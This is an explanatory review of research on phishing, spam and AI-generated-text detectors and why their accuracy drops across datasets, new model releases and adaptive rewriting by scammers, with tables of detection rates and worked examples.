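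Some of these classifiers had stopped distinguishing phishing from legitimate email. Those trained on a 2024 collection that is four-fifths phishing scored almost the same on the other collections as a program that flags every email. On a collection where 16% of the emails were phishing, for example, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.27, and their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.28. They caught nearly all the phishing but flagged the legitimate mail too, so the drop in F1 doesn't show that phishing had become harder to catch.

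Besides being written by a language model, E-PhishLLM differs from the older collections in the topics and kinds of workplace it covers, and about 30% of its emails are in Italian or German. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the legitimate and the phishing emails, so a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising machine text.

Rewording an email while keeping the rest the same gives a cleaner measurement. Toth and colleagues started with 3,300 real emails, divided into phishing, spam and valid mail, and had a language model simply rewrite each one, including the valid ones, in six versions. The versions varied in length and in whether they named a well-known company or an invented one. The researchers then asked two language models, which they had not trained for the task, to classify all 23,100 originals and rewrites.

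The rewrites reduced the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, but not that of the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was up to 2 points more accurate on the rewrites than on the originals. Given only the subject and body, Qwen passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid and flagged 29 valid emails as phishing, while Gemini passed only 33 phishing emails but flagged 398 valid ones. Some of Gemini's success therefore comes from flagging emails more readily, and the false alarms might annoy an office that receives mostly honest mail. Even so, plain rewriting no longer seems to make phishing much harder for a strong general-purpose model to detect.

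Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, also did well in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails tailored to individual victims. It reached 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails with no false alarms. Fully automated emails deceived 54% of people, the same share as emails written by human experts, so an email can persuade its target and still be easy for a language model to recognise.

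In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them unchanged on 88 emails by ChatGPT and Llama 3. The best classifiers caught all 88, which is the most optimistic result for simple classifiers, but the test was small. Researchers haven't yet run this transfer test on fake reviews.

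Kulal and colleagues tried 30 combinations of classifier, text features and cleaning steps, which detected between 47 and 100% of the machine-written phishing emails. One classifier's detection rate fell from 93 to 47% when the team corrected spelling and split joined words before classification, steps meant to make detection more reliable. Someone who had to choose a classifier before seeing these emails couldn't have counted on picking one that caught them all.

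The way the researchers selected the emails probably made them easier to catch. The models produced about 300, and the researchers kept those that looked most like real phishing, which may well have been those with the most familiar signs. The researchers prompted the models for brand impersonation and misleading links, both standard in older phishing, and didn't ask them to evade a detector. All the legitimate emails in training came from employees of the energy company Enron around the year 2000, so a classifier could do well by flagging anything that didn't read like office mail from that company.

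*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) lists losses from rewriting of 6.5 points for Naive Bayes, 8.25 for logistic regression, 9.0 for the SVM and 4.24 for GPT-4. These figures appear in its review of earlier work and exactly match Afane and colleagues' results on the fraud emails, so they shouldn't count as a second experiment.

The tests with thousands of emails show that classical classifiers lose a great deal of accuracy on a different collection of emails, whoever wrote them, and that plain rewriting doesn't necessarily reduce a strong language model's accuracy. The test with 600 phishing emails shows a substantial loss from targeted rewriting. The two tests with only 63 and 88 new emails are too small to overturn these results, and their findings point in opposite directions.

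### Half the spam in the junk folder

None of this shows how often attackers use language models, or what share of their emails filters still stop. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, studied real attacks in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. They used unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

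Spammers don't say whether a model wrote their emails, so recent spam has no certain labels. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) instead uses emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 as a baseline. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so the share that an AI-text detector flags is its false alarm rate on real spam, which is more useful than a rate measured on essays or news. The researchers could then run the same detector on later months and see how far the share of flagged emails rose above that baseline.

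They estimate that by April 2025 language models wrote about 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise, a targeted fraud that typically asks a senior employee, such as the chief financial officer, to transfer money. Both figures are meant as minimums because AI-text detectors miss some machine-written text.

The calibration assumes that human spammers still write much as they did in 2022. Suppose, hypothetically, that their style had changed enough to raise the false alarm rate to 5%. The formula from the disinformation study would still give a machine-written share of at least 48% for spam. The machine-written share of business email compromise would be more doubtful, since its minimum would drop from 14% to about 9%.

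The estimate covers only emails that Barracuda had caught. It shows that the company's filters were still stopping a great deal of machine-written spam more than two years after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that filters stop working once language models write the text. Barracuda says only that most of the email in the average junk folder is probably machine-written. The university's announcement, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), extends this claim to all spam, which the data do not support.

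A filter could lose a lot of accuracy without much change in the 51% machine-written share of caught spam. Suppose spammers send 1,000 emails, 673 written by language models and 327 by people, and the filter catches 99% of the human-written emails but only half of the machine-written ones. It catches about 324 human-written and 337 machine-written emails, so 51% of the caught spam is machine-written. The other 336 machine-written emails reach inboxes, along with 3 human-written ones. The caught spam would also be 51% machine-written if machines wrote 51% of all the spam sent and the filter caught both kinds equally well, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart from caught spam alone.

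The low figure for business email compromise is uncertain for the same reason. Barracuda suggests that these attacks depend on precision, which would give attackers less reason to use a tool that mainly helps them send more emails. But machine-written attacks would also be rare among those the filter caught if they got past it more often than human-written ones.

The machine-written emails were more formal than the human ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but about as urgent. Attackers also seem to have used models to write several versions of the same message, perhaps to see which got through. Wang quotes Wei Hao, the lead researcher, as saying that the better writing makes spam harder to detect. That may be true, but the data can't confirm it because it includes only spam that was detected.

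GPT-4o's rewrites got past filters in the laboratory partly because the researchers told it to avoid urgency. The machine-written emails in Barracuda's collection still relied on urgency, so most attackers whose emails Barracuda caught were apparently doing something closer to plain rewriting. The laboratory loss from targeted rewriting therefore probably overstates what filters lost to these attackers. However, the filter may have missed calmer emails, which would then be absent from the comparison.

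### What got through

Phishing emails that pass every filter appear in reports from people who noticed them. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (2025) analyses ten months of such reports from five companies. To study the emails, the researchers had to build a tool that could get past cloaking, in which a phishing site tries to recognise automated visitors and hides its real content from them. At least some of the successful attackers had therefore worked to defeat the programs that check links. No one can tell from the reports whether machine writing helped without working out which emails a model wrote.

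Newer figures from the security industry don't measure accuracy either. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that the email security company Cofense identified a malicious email every 19 seconds on average in 2025, or about 1.7 million in the year. Like the review platforms' totals, this figure covers only what the company caught. Measuring accuracy in use would require a random sample of delivered mail checked by hand, which few companies would want to share.

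### How phishing detectors age

In June 2026, Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, measured how phishing detectors age over several years. Although they discuss email at length, their detectors judge web addresses and never read an email's text. Each detector uses features such as the characters in an address and whether it redirects the visitor. They took about 10,000 addresses from each of four datasets, trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on those from 2016, and tested it on later ones:

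| Year of the addresses | Phishing addresses caught | Legitimate addresses flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% | 75.5 points |
| 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% | 34.8 points |
| 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% | 32.5 points |
| 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 37.6 points |

The last column roughly measures how well the detector separates phishing from legitimate addresses. A detector that flagged addresses at random would have a difference of zero. More than half of the difference had disappeared by 2019. The detector got no worse after that, and by this measure it did slightly better on addresses from 2024 than on those from 2019, which doesn't fit a steady decline with age. Phishers might have suddenly changed how they chose their addresses, but the data come from several repositories, and some of the drop could reflect different ways of collecting them.

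A random forest trained on addresses from 2021 caught 68.9% of the phishing addresses from 2024, 12 percentage points more than the one trained on addresses from 2016, with almost the same false alarm rate. Fernando and Komninos also partly restored the older detector's performance by adding a step that overrules it when an address is closer to known examples of the opposite class. With that step, the 2016 detector caught 74.1% of the phishing addresses from 2024 and flagged 10.3% of the legitimate ones.

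Kulal and colleagues report comparable evidence for classifiers that read the text of emails. Their best classifier had an F1 of 99.5% on phishing from 2005 to 2014, the same years as its training emails. Its F1 was 84.4% on a test that combined phishing from 2015 to 2024 with legitimate emails slightly newer than those in the first test. About a third of the later phishing came from a different collection, so age isn't the only possible cause of the drop. Most of the 2015 to 2024 period came before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that a phishing classifier that isn't retrained could lose 15 points of F1 even while people were still writing nearly all of the emails.

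## How suddenly detection fails when a new model is released

A classifier that does worse in one decade than in the last may have declined steadily or failed within a month. The phishing tests compared periods too long to show which. Nakajima and Mizuno came much closer to answering this in a study published in October 2026, which tested detectors on 23 language model versions in order of release.

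The experiment tests AI-text detectors on scientific abstracts, so it contains no deception. It measures whether a detector that has learned the style of older models recognises that of a new one. The results apply to a deception classifier only to the extent that it relies on machine style, as the fake-news classifiers did when every machine-written article in their training set was fake. Such a classifier could suddenly start missing fakes when a new model writes differently. A phishing filter that detects urgency or requests for passwords might lose no accuracy at the same release, because scammers would ask the new model for much the same emails.

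Testing deception classifiers release by release would require fakes from many model versions, and such fakes are scarce. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) reports that the open datasets of machine-written fake news come mostly from GPT-3.5. The paper also tests its own detector on articles newly generated with GPT-Neo, GPT-J and a small Llama 2, which date from 2021 and 2023. The detector beat the next best one by 2 to 4 points of accuracy, but results on models this old are a poor guide to its accuracy on a current release.

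### One detector, four kinds of upkeep

Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in PNAS, a journal covering all the sciences. Each model version reduced an abstract to bullet points and then expanded the points into a new abstract. The prompts asked only for rewriting and didn't mention detectors. Of the 23 versions, 14 came from OpenAI, 4 from Meta and 5 from Alibaba's Qwen series. The oldest dates from June 2023 and the newest from August 2026.

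Each detector was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 3,164 human abstracts and one machine rewrite of each. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, using papers that were not used to train any detector, and then tested the detector on another 791 papers. In all the texts, they converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar characters to plain ones so that detectors could not recognise the rewrites by their typography.

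The four maintenance scenarios differ only in which versions supplied the rewrites for training:

| Rewrites used in training | What this represents | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The version being tested | A detector built with full access to the new model | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | A detector retrained as soon as a version appears | Median 99.3% |
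| Only the earlier versions from the same company | A new version in use before the owner has examples of it | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% and 3.8% for the other two |
| Only the company's earliest version in the study | A fixed detector | Anywhere from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the version |

The third scenario covers 20 versions because the earliest from each company has no predecessor. The median detection rate was 95.4% for the 18 versions with good results. The rate was 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse series with downloadable weights. It had been 99.2% for Meta's previous release, Llama 4 Maverick.

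In the third scenario, the owner has retrained the detectors on every release except the newest. Their 18 good results suggest that a detector updated this way will usually still work on the next release, but they are little evidence about a detector that nobody updates. A detector not updated after GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, which is a lower rate than it flagged human abstracts. By contrast, a detector not updated after Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, the newest Qwen model in the study.

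Detectors trained on rewrites by GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer caught 100.0% and 97.4% of them respectively, so both models' text could still be told apart from human writing. The older detectors had learned differences that no longer applied. This supports the maintenance view's claim that machine text remains distinguishable, and counts against the idea that detectors fail because models are converging on human writing. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, found something similar for essays on two questions from the GRE, an American admissions test. Each detector was trained on an OpenAI model, ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and did very well on essays by that model.

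The two failures also don't depend on one choice of detector, threshold or prompt. These are the detection rates when the detector had trained only on earlier versions:

| Variation | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Threshold that flags 5% of human abstracts | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Simple detector based on word frequencies | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Prompt asking for "academic language" | 5.8% | 15.3% |
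| Prompt asking for more clarity and coherence | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The last two rows come from only 500 abstracts, which made every detector weaker. When the prompt asked for clarity and coherence, even detectors trained on the version that wrote the rewrites caught a median of 75.9% of them. The collapse is still clear, because the detector trained on GPT-5 caught 95.1% of GPT-5's rewrites under that prompt.

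### Why months are a poor unit

If detectors wore out with age, a longer gap between a new version and the last one in training should lead to a larger loss. The dates in the study, which come from model identifiers and file records and can differ from the public announcements, don't fit this:

| New version | Latest version in training | Days between them | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | 98 | 85.5% |
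| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 115 | 26.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 | 126 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | 223 | 94.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Llama 4 Maverick | 495 | 3.8% |

One detector lost most of its accuracy within about four months, while another lost almost none. Fixed detectors differ just as much. One frozen at GPT-4 was useless by the time GPT-5 came out 26 months later, while one frozen at Qwen2.5 still worked well after nearly 23 months.

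A detector trained on earlier OpenAI models worked on each of the five versions released in the 22 months after GPT-4, but then failed on GPT-5. A detector with GPT-5 in its training data worked on the next seven versions, released over more than ten months. An average rate of decline would hide this sudden failure, and anyone who measured the monthly loss in accuracy during either stable period would have expected the detector to keep working for a long time.

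Counting releases is better but still doesn't give a reliable forecast. Two failures in 20 releases is a rate of 10%, and if the releases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. Each company builds on its own earlier models, so the releases aren't independent and even that range is too narrow. A major redesign doesn't give much warning of a failure either. Llama 4 introduced a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each word, and Qwen3 also changed its architecture, yet the older detectors recognised text from both.

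Other studies also find that a model's age is a poor guide to how hard its text is to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) plotted the accuracy of two detectors against the release dates of the models that wrote the text. One detector's F1 rose by 0.109 per year of release date, so newer models were easier to detect. The other's rose by less, and the rise could have been chance. The likely reason is that the older models in the test were small open ones that were rare in the detectors' training data.

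Detectors can look durable in tests that stop before a major change in style. *M4* (2023) trained a detector on ChatGPT's output from March 2023 and found that it still worked on output from that September. In the test by Kristanto and colleagues, a detector trained on GPT-3.5's output was 95.3% accurate on GPT-3.5, 91.6% on GPT-4 and 90.9% on Claude 3 Opus. Both results are believable, but no one could have predicted from them what happened with GPT-5.

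A detector that fails on a new model from the first day may still appear to decline gradually, because writers don't all switch models on release day. Suppose a detector catches 95% of text from older versions and 26.6% from a new one. If the new version produces a fifth of the machine text after one month, the overall detection rate is about 81%. If it produces half after three months, the rate is about 61%. The overall rate falls because the share of text from the new version grows, while the detection rate for each version stays the same.

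### How far the vocabulary moved

Models' wording changes from version to version. Two people compared 80 of the rewritten abstracts, 40 by GPT-5 and 40 by Llama 4 Maverick, with the originals. Llama used "we" less often than the original in 28 of its rewrites, and GPT-5 did so in 7. GPT-5 used more em dashes than the original in 13 rewrites, and Llama did so in none. A detector that had learned to associate a lack of "we" with machine writing would have had much less evidence to use when GPT-5 wrote the abstract.

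Nakajima and Mizuno measured such differences by counting how often each word occurs in all of a version's rewrites. They then compared pairs of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. To calculate it for word frequencies P and Q, one first takes their average, M. The divergence is then the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, that of P from M and that of Q from M:

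JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". Model A uses "show" 90% of the time and model B 80%, so the average is 85% "show" and 15% "reveal". With logarithms to base 2, A's divergence from the average is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.15), or about 0.016. B's is about 0.013, and the mean of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.014. If a new version of B uses "show" only 10% of the time, the average becomes 50% for each word and the divergence rises to 0.53. A detector that had learned to flag "show" as B's more common word would miss most of the new version's text.

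The real calculation covers thousands of words and all 253 pairs of versions. For each pair, Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each version, tested it on the other, and averaged the two detection rates. The rank correlation between divergence and detection rate was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger divergence always went with a lower detection rate. It was −0.92 for versions from the same company and −0.74 for versions from different companies. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

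Time between releases doesn't explain the correlation, which was still −0.79 after the researchers adjusted for it. Which company made a model doesn't matter much either. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from around the same time, but one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as GPT-4. Models from the same period seem to write more alike than distant generations from one developer.

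Ren and colleagues found a similar relationship using a different measure. The harder it was to tell two models' outputs apart, the better a detector trained on one model recognised the other's.

Vocabulary may be only a marker for other changes that matter more, such as sentence structure. The measure is still useful because a detector's owner can calculate it from a sample of the new model's rewrites on the day of release, without knowing the model's size or design, which companies often keep secret. Any cutoff for how much divergence should cause alarm would be a guess, because there are only two collapses to learn from.

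### Older models can escape too

A detector trained only on the latest models after a new release can miss rewrites by older models. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI versions in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the older version caught fewer than half of the newer version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the newer version caught fewer than half of the older version's in 41.

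A scammer therefore doesn't need the latest model to get past a detector of machine style. All 23 versions were still available in September 2026, including a version of GPT-4 from more than three years earlier. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also keep using it after its developer releases a newer one.

### The price of covering every version

Nakajima and Mizuno first tried to cover all 23 versions at once by running a separate detector for each and flagging an abstract if any detector did. This caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each detector flags 1% of human abstracts on its own, and the detectors don't all flag the same ones. If their false alarms had been independent, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.

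The researchers then trained a single detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of the rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though it had trained on some of them. It had probably seen fewer than 140, since the training set contained only one rewrite per paper. Training the detector on every available rewrite didn't help. It then missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the researchers divided the papers between training and testing.

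The study's supplement describes a better option than these two screens, which the abstract presents as a choice between many false alarms and many misses. The researchers kept the 23 separate detectors but applied one threshold to the highest score that any of them gave a text. This reduced false alarms to 1.1%. The group still caught a median of 99.3% of the rewrites, and it did at least as well as the single detector on every version. It missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, about half as many as the single detector. Broad coverage therefore causes fewer false alarms than the abstract suggests, though it requires training and running 23 models.

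Training on several companies' models can also help a detector catch rewrites by a new version it has not seen, though not always. A detector trained on the 22 versions released before Muse-Glimmer caught 42.5% of its rewrites, while one trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8%. The 3.8% figure, the most dramatic in the study, therefore depends partly on training with one company's models. For GPT-5, the wider training made almost no difference. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions from the three companies caught 26.7% of its rewrites, compared with 26.6% for one trained only on OpenAI's.

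### What a commercial detector missed

A company that sells a detector can train it on far more text than two researchers can. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram, a commercial detector, 400 rewrites by each version and 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram flagged one human abstract, a false alarm rate of 0.02%. The researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written, which is the method most favourable to Pangram.

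Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5, the lowest share for any version, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the highest. The share missed was not significantly related to release date. Detectors trained on GPT-5's predecessors did very badly on GPT-5, but there had been time to train Pangram, a commercial product, on its text. The Pangram version tested dates from May 2026, about nine months after GPT-5's release and three months before Muse-Glimmer's. An earlier version missed two thirds of GPT-5.4's abstracts soon after that model's release, until an update recovered most of the lost accuracy.

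Pangram also misses rewrites for reasons other than a new release. Its results by field imply that it missed about 32% of all the rewrites, most of them by models that had been out for months or years. It missed 45.2% in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences, although the same models wrote both sets. The baseline for judging its 79.8% miss rate on Muse-Glimmer is therefore its typical miss rate of about a third.

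Pangram may have given some of the missed texts raised scores that still fell below its threshold. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had leading models write passages for mathematics papers and gave Pangram the source code of the text. The version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested flagged 13.4% of the machine-written proofs under its own settings, and 36.8% when Huang and colleagues changed the threshold to allow 0.1% false alarms. The same change raised the rate for its successor, Pangram 4, from 36.3% to 87.5%. Proofs are an unusual kind of text, but the result shows how many misses can come from a cautious threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno used only Pangram's verdicts, so their figures can't show how many misses came from a cautious threshold and how many from an inability to recognise Muse-Glimmer's style.

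### Why an earlier benchmark found smaller losses

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had already tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families and mostly found losses of a few points. The texts included news, stories, medical answers, social media posts and peer reviews, and each version wrote 150 of each kind. These are average AUROC scores for Fast-DetectGPT and for RADAR, a detector that learned by competing against a program that paraphrases machine text.

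| Change of version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet, June to October 2024 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku, March to October 2024 | 0.91 → 0.65 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

Detection seems to have collapsed only with the change in Claude Haiku, and only for one of the two detectors. On peer reviews, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.94 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while RADAR rose from 0.67 to 0.82. Yu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models in a family are harder to detect, but the Qwen results suggest the opposite.

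Their benchmark covers models released before 2025, so it includes neither GPT-5 nor Muse-Glimmer. It also uses AUROC, which can make the same loss look much smaller than a detection rate does. Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine texts form two bell curves of equal width, and the machine curve moves steadily towards the human one. With the gap between their averages in standard deviations, the two measures fall like this:

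| Gap between average scores | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |

When the gap shrinks from 3 to 2, AUROC falls by about 6 points and the detection rate by 38. With a strict threshold, steady drift can therefore look like a sudden failure.

Nakajima and Mizuno's own figures suggest that the sudden failures they found do not come mostly from their choice of measure, because the scores themselves appear to have dropped sharply at two releases. They reported detection rates at false alarm rates of 0.5, 1 and 5%, and under the bell-curve assumption each one implies a gap between the averages. All three imply a gap of 1.7 to 1.8 for GPT-5 and a little under 0.6 for Muse-Glimmer. For the other 18 versions, the gap must have been at least 3.4. These rough estimates correspond to AUROCs of about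 0.89 for GPT-5 and 0.65 for Muse-Glimmer, so a benchmark like EvoBench would have shown a moderate loss for GPT-5.

A detector that starts out weak also has less accuracy to lose. Nakajima and Mizuno tried four ready-made detectors, including RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, on the scientific abstracts. None of them caught more than 30.3% of any version's rewrites at a false alarm rate of 1%. RADAR had an AUROC of 0.898 on Llama 4 Maverick but caught only 17.0% of that model's rewrites. A small change in AUROC between versions is not reassuring if the detector misses most of the text from both.

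Yu and colleagues recommend including the first version of each model family in the training data, so that detectors need retraining less often. Adding the first GPT-4 to one detector's training set raised its AUROC on later GPT-4 versions by about 5 points. Adding the first GPT-4o raised AUROC on its successors by only about 1 point. The advice seems sound while a family's style stays similar. The detector frozen at Qwen2.5 stayed accurate for a long time under that condition, but the one frozen at GPT-4 lost accuracy once the style changed.

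### Detectors said to be stable

Some researchers look for features of machine text that don't change between model versions. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes rhythm as one such feature. Their detector uses a small language model to calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it, and treats the sequence of probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording. A wavelet transform splits the signal into quick and slow fluctuations, and an image classifier looks for patterns in the result.

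Liu and colleagues trained the detector on text from 11 older models and tested it on EvoBench. Its AUROC changed by no more than 0.009 between versions of GPT-4o, compared with 0.068 for Fast-DetectGPT. It was less stable between versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where its AUROC changed by up to 0.068 and 0.087, respectively.

Its average AUROC on GPT-4o was 0.85, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much of that text it would catch at a fixed false alarm rate. On text from the older models, the same detector had a similar AUROC of 0.84 but caught only 7.8% at a strict false alarm rate of 0.1%. A second version, also trained on deliberately altered text, caught 54.7% at that rate but had a lower AUROC on EvoBench. RepreGuard, another detector in the comparison, was also very stable on GPT-4o, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.66, so it was about equally poor at recognising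 every version.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) makes a stronger claim. Its detector learns what machine text has in common and treats human writing as the exception. After training on text from older models, it reached a perfect AUROC on news articles by GPT-4o. But it scored 93.2 out of 100 on a mixture of text by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama, which are all older than GPT-4o, so the news articles may just have been an easy test.

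These tests did not include GPT-5 for either detector, and a feature that looks universal can fail on it. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much the transitions between sentences vary. In text from the models it was trained on, transitions varied more than in human writing. GPT-5's transitions varied less than human ones, and the detector treated low variation as human. It therefore missed 61.64% of GPT-5's documents while flagging only 0.66% of human ones. Adding GPT-5 to the training data improved the results but didn't solve the problem.

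A new model can defeat one detector while another still recognises its text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, two classifiers trained on different benchmarks both recognised text by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but one failed on GPT-5.2 and did well on Gemini, while the other did the reverse.

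## What changes when the writer adapts to the detector

When a company releases a new language model, the text that detectors judge changes for reasons unrelated to the detectors, whereas a scammer may rewrite an email specifically to get it past a filter. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued that such deliberate adaptation needs its own theory, because methods for handling ordinary drift allow for data that changes over time but not in response to the classifier. They treated spam filtering as a two-player game.

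### What a spammer can afford to change

In this game, the owner trains a filter and puts it into service, the spammer alters messages to get past it, and the owner can respond with a new filter. Honest senders don't alter their messages. Each alteration has a drawback for the spammer, such as extra effort or a weaker sales pitch, so the spammer alters a message only if the gain from getting it delivered is larger than the drawback.

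Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer adapting to a spam filter, using 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam email delivered and lost one for each word added. Naive Bayes, then the standard spam classifier, missed 94 of the spam emails in their original form and all 481 after the spammer altered them. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the classifier missed 408. It wrongly flagged two legitimate emails in every version, so monitoring only false alarms would not have revealed the missed spam.

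The team also built a filter designed for a spammer who adapts. It estimates how likely an incoming email is to be a disguised version of spam that the spammer could afford to change. This filter missed 93 emails when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, with at most one false alarm. But it had a large advantage, because its owner knew exactly what each change cost the spammer, while the spammer planned for the old filter.

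When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, they never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer borrowed words typical of honest mail, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of honest mail. The spammer then dropped those words, and they became useful signs again. Retraining kept the filter working but never gave it a lasting advantage.

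### When rewriting gets cheaper

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the game to anyone who wants a favourable decision, including people who deserve one. One player publishes a rule, and the other sees it and decides whether to change what the rule will judge. The paper's first example is a school that favours applicants from homes with many books. Parents can exploit this rule by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

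An example with invented figures shows why the cost of a change matters so much. A shop's classifier scores each review from 0 to 100 and flags any review above 50. The scores of 100 fake reviews are spread evenly from 40 to 90, so it flags 80 of them. Each fake that gets past the classifier is worth $2 to the seller, who has to pay for every point a rewrite takes off the score.

| Cost of lowering the score by one point | Largest reduction worth paying for | Fakes that cross the threshold | Detection rate |
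|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worth it | None | 0 | 80% |
| $0.20 | 10 points | 20 | 60% |
| $0.10 | 20 points | 40 | 40% |
| $0.05 | 40 points | 80 | 0% |

Every row uses the same classifier. It catches most of the fakes when rewriting costs $0.20 a point, but none when the cost falls to $0.05.

If the owner knows that sellers can afford to lower a review's score by 10 points, the owner can bring the detection rate back to 80% by lowering the threshold from 50 to 40. Hardt and colleagues prove that this kind of shift can be close to the best possible response for a broad class of cost functions. But the classifier now also flags honest reviews with scores between 40 and 50, unless their writers rewrite them too. If lowering the score cost $0.05 a point, the threshold would have to drop to 10, and the classifier might flag most of the honest reviews.

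A better option is to rely on features that a writer can't change without losing something. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers lose nothing by changing the number of words, but that a spam message without its links or phone numbers may no longer serve its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the spammers gamed it only a little. The researchers simulated the spammers' responses and chose the penalty for changing each feature somewhat arbitrarily, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for any particular figure.

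This fits Microsoft's argument about phishing, since language models make wording cheaper to change but don't remove the need for a link.

### Rewriting for one judge or another

A writer also has to know which judge to fool. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested how much this matters using 505 personal stories. In 243 of them, people described something that had happened to them in the past six months. In the other 262, people made up a story from a short summary of someone else's experience.

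The researchers used two classifiers, both trained on other stories from the same collection. One counted words and short phrases, and the other was a fine-tuned version of FLAN-T5, a small language model. They also recruited people to judge the stories. Those who rated truthfulness directly did no better than chance, so the main comparison uses people who rated only how detailed each story was, on the theory that true stories contain more detail.

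In the first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the invented stories to seem truthful to people. In the second, GPT-4o wrote one version for people who judge by detail and another for the word-count classifier, with partial information about how it worked. The true stories were unchanged.

| Rewriting of the invented stories | Word-count classifier, accuracy | Fine-tuned classifier, accuracy | People rating detail, AUROC |
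|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 78% | 0.58 |
| For people, without guidance | 64% | 71% | 0.56 |
| For people, with details nobody can check | 65% | 77% | 0.47 |
| For people who judge by detail | 63% | Not tested | 0.50 |
| For the word-count classifier | 51% | Not tested | 0.61 |

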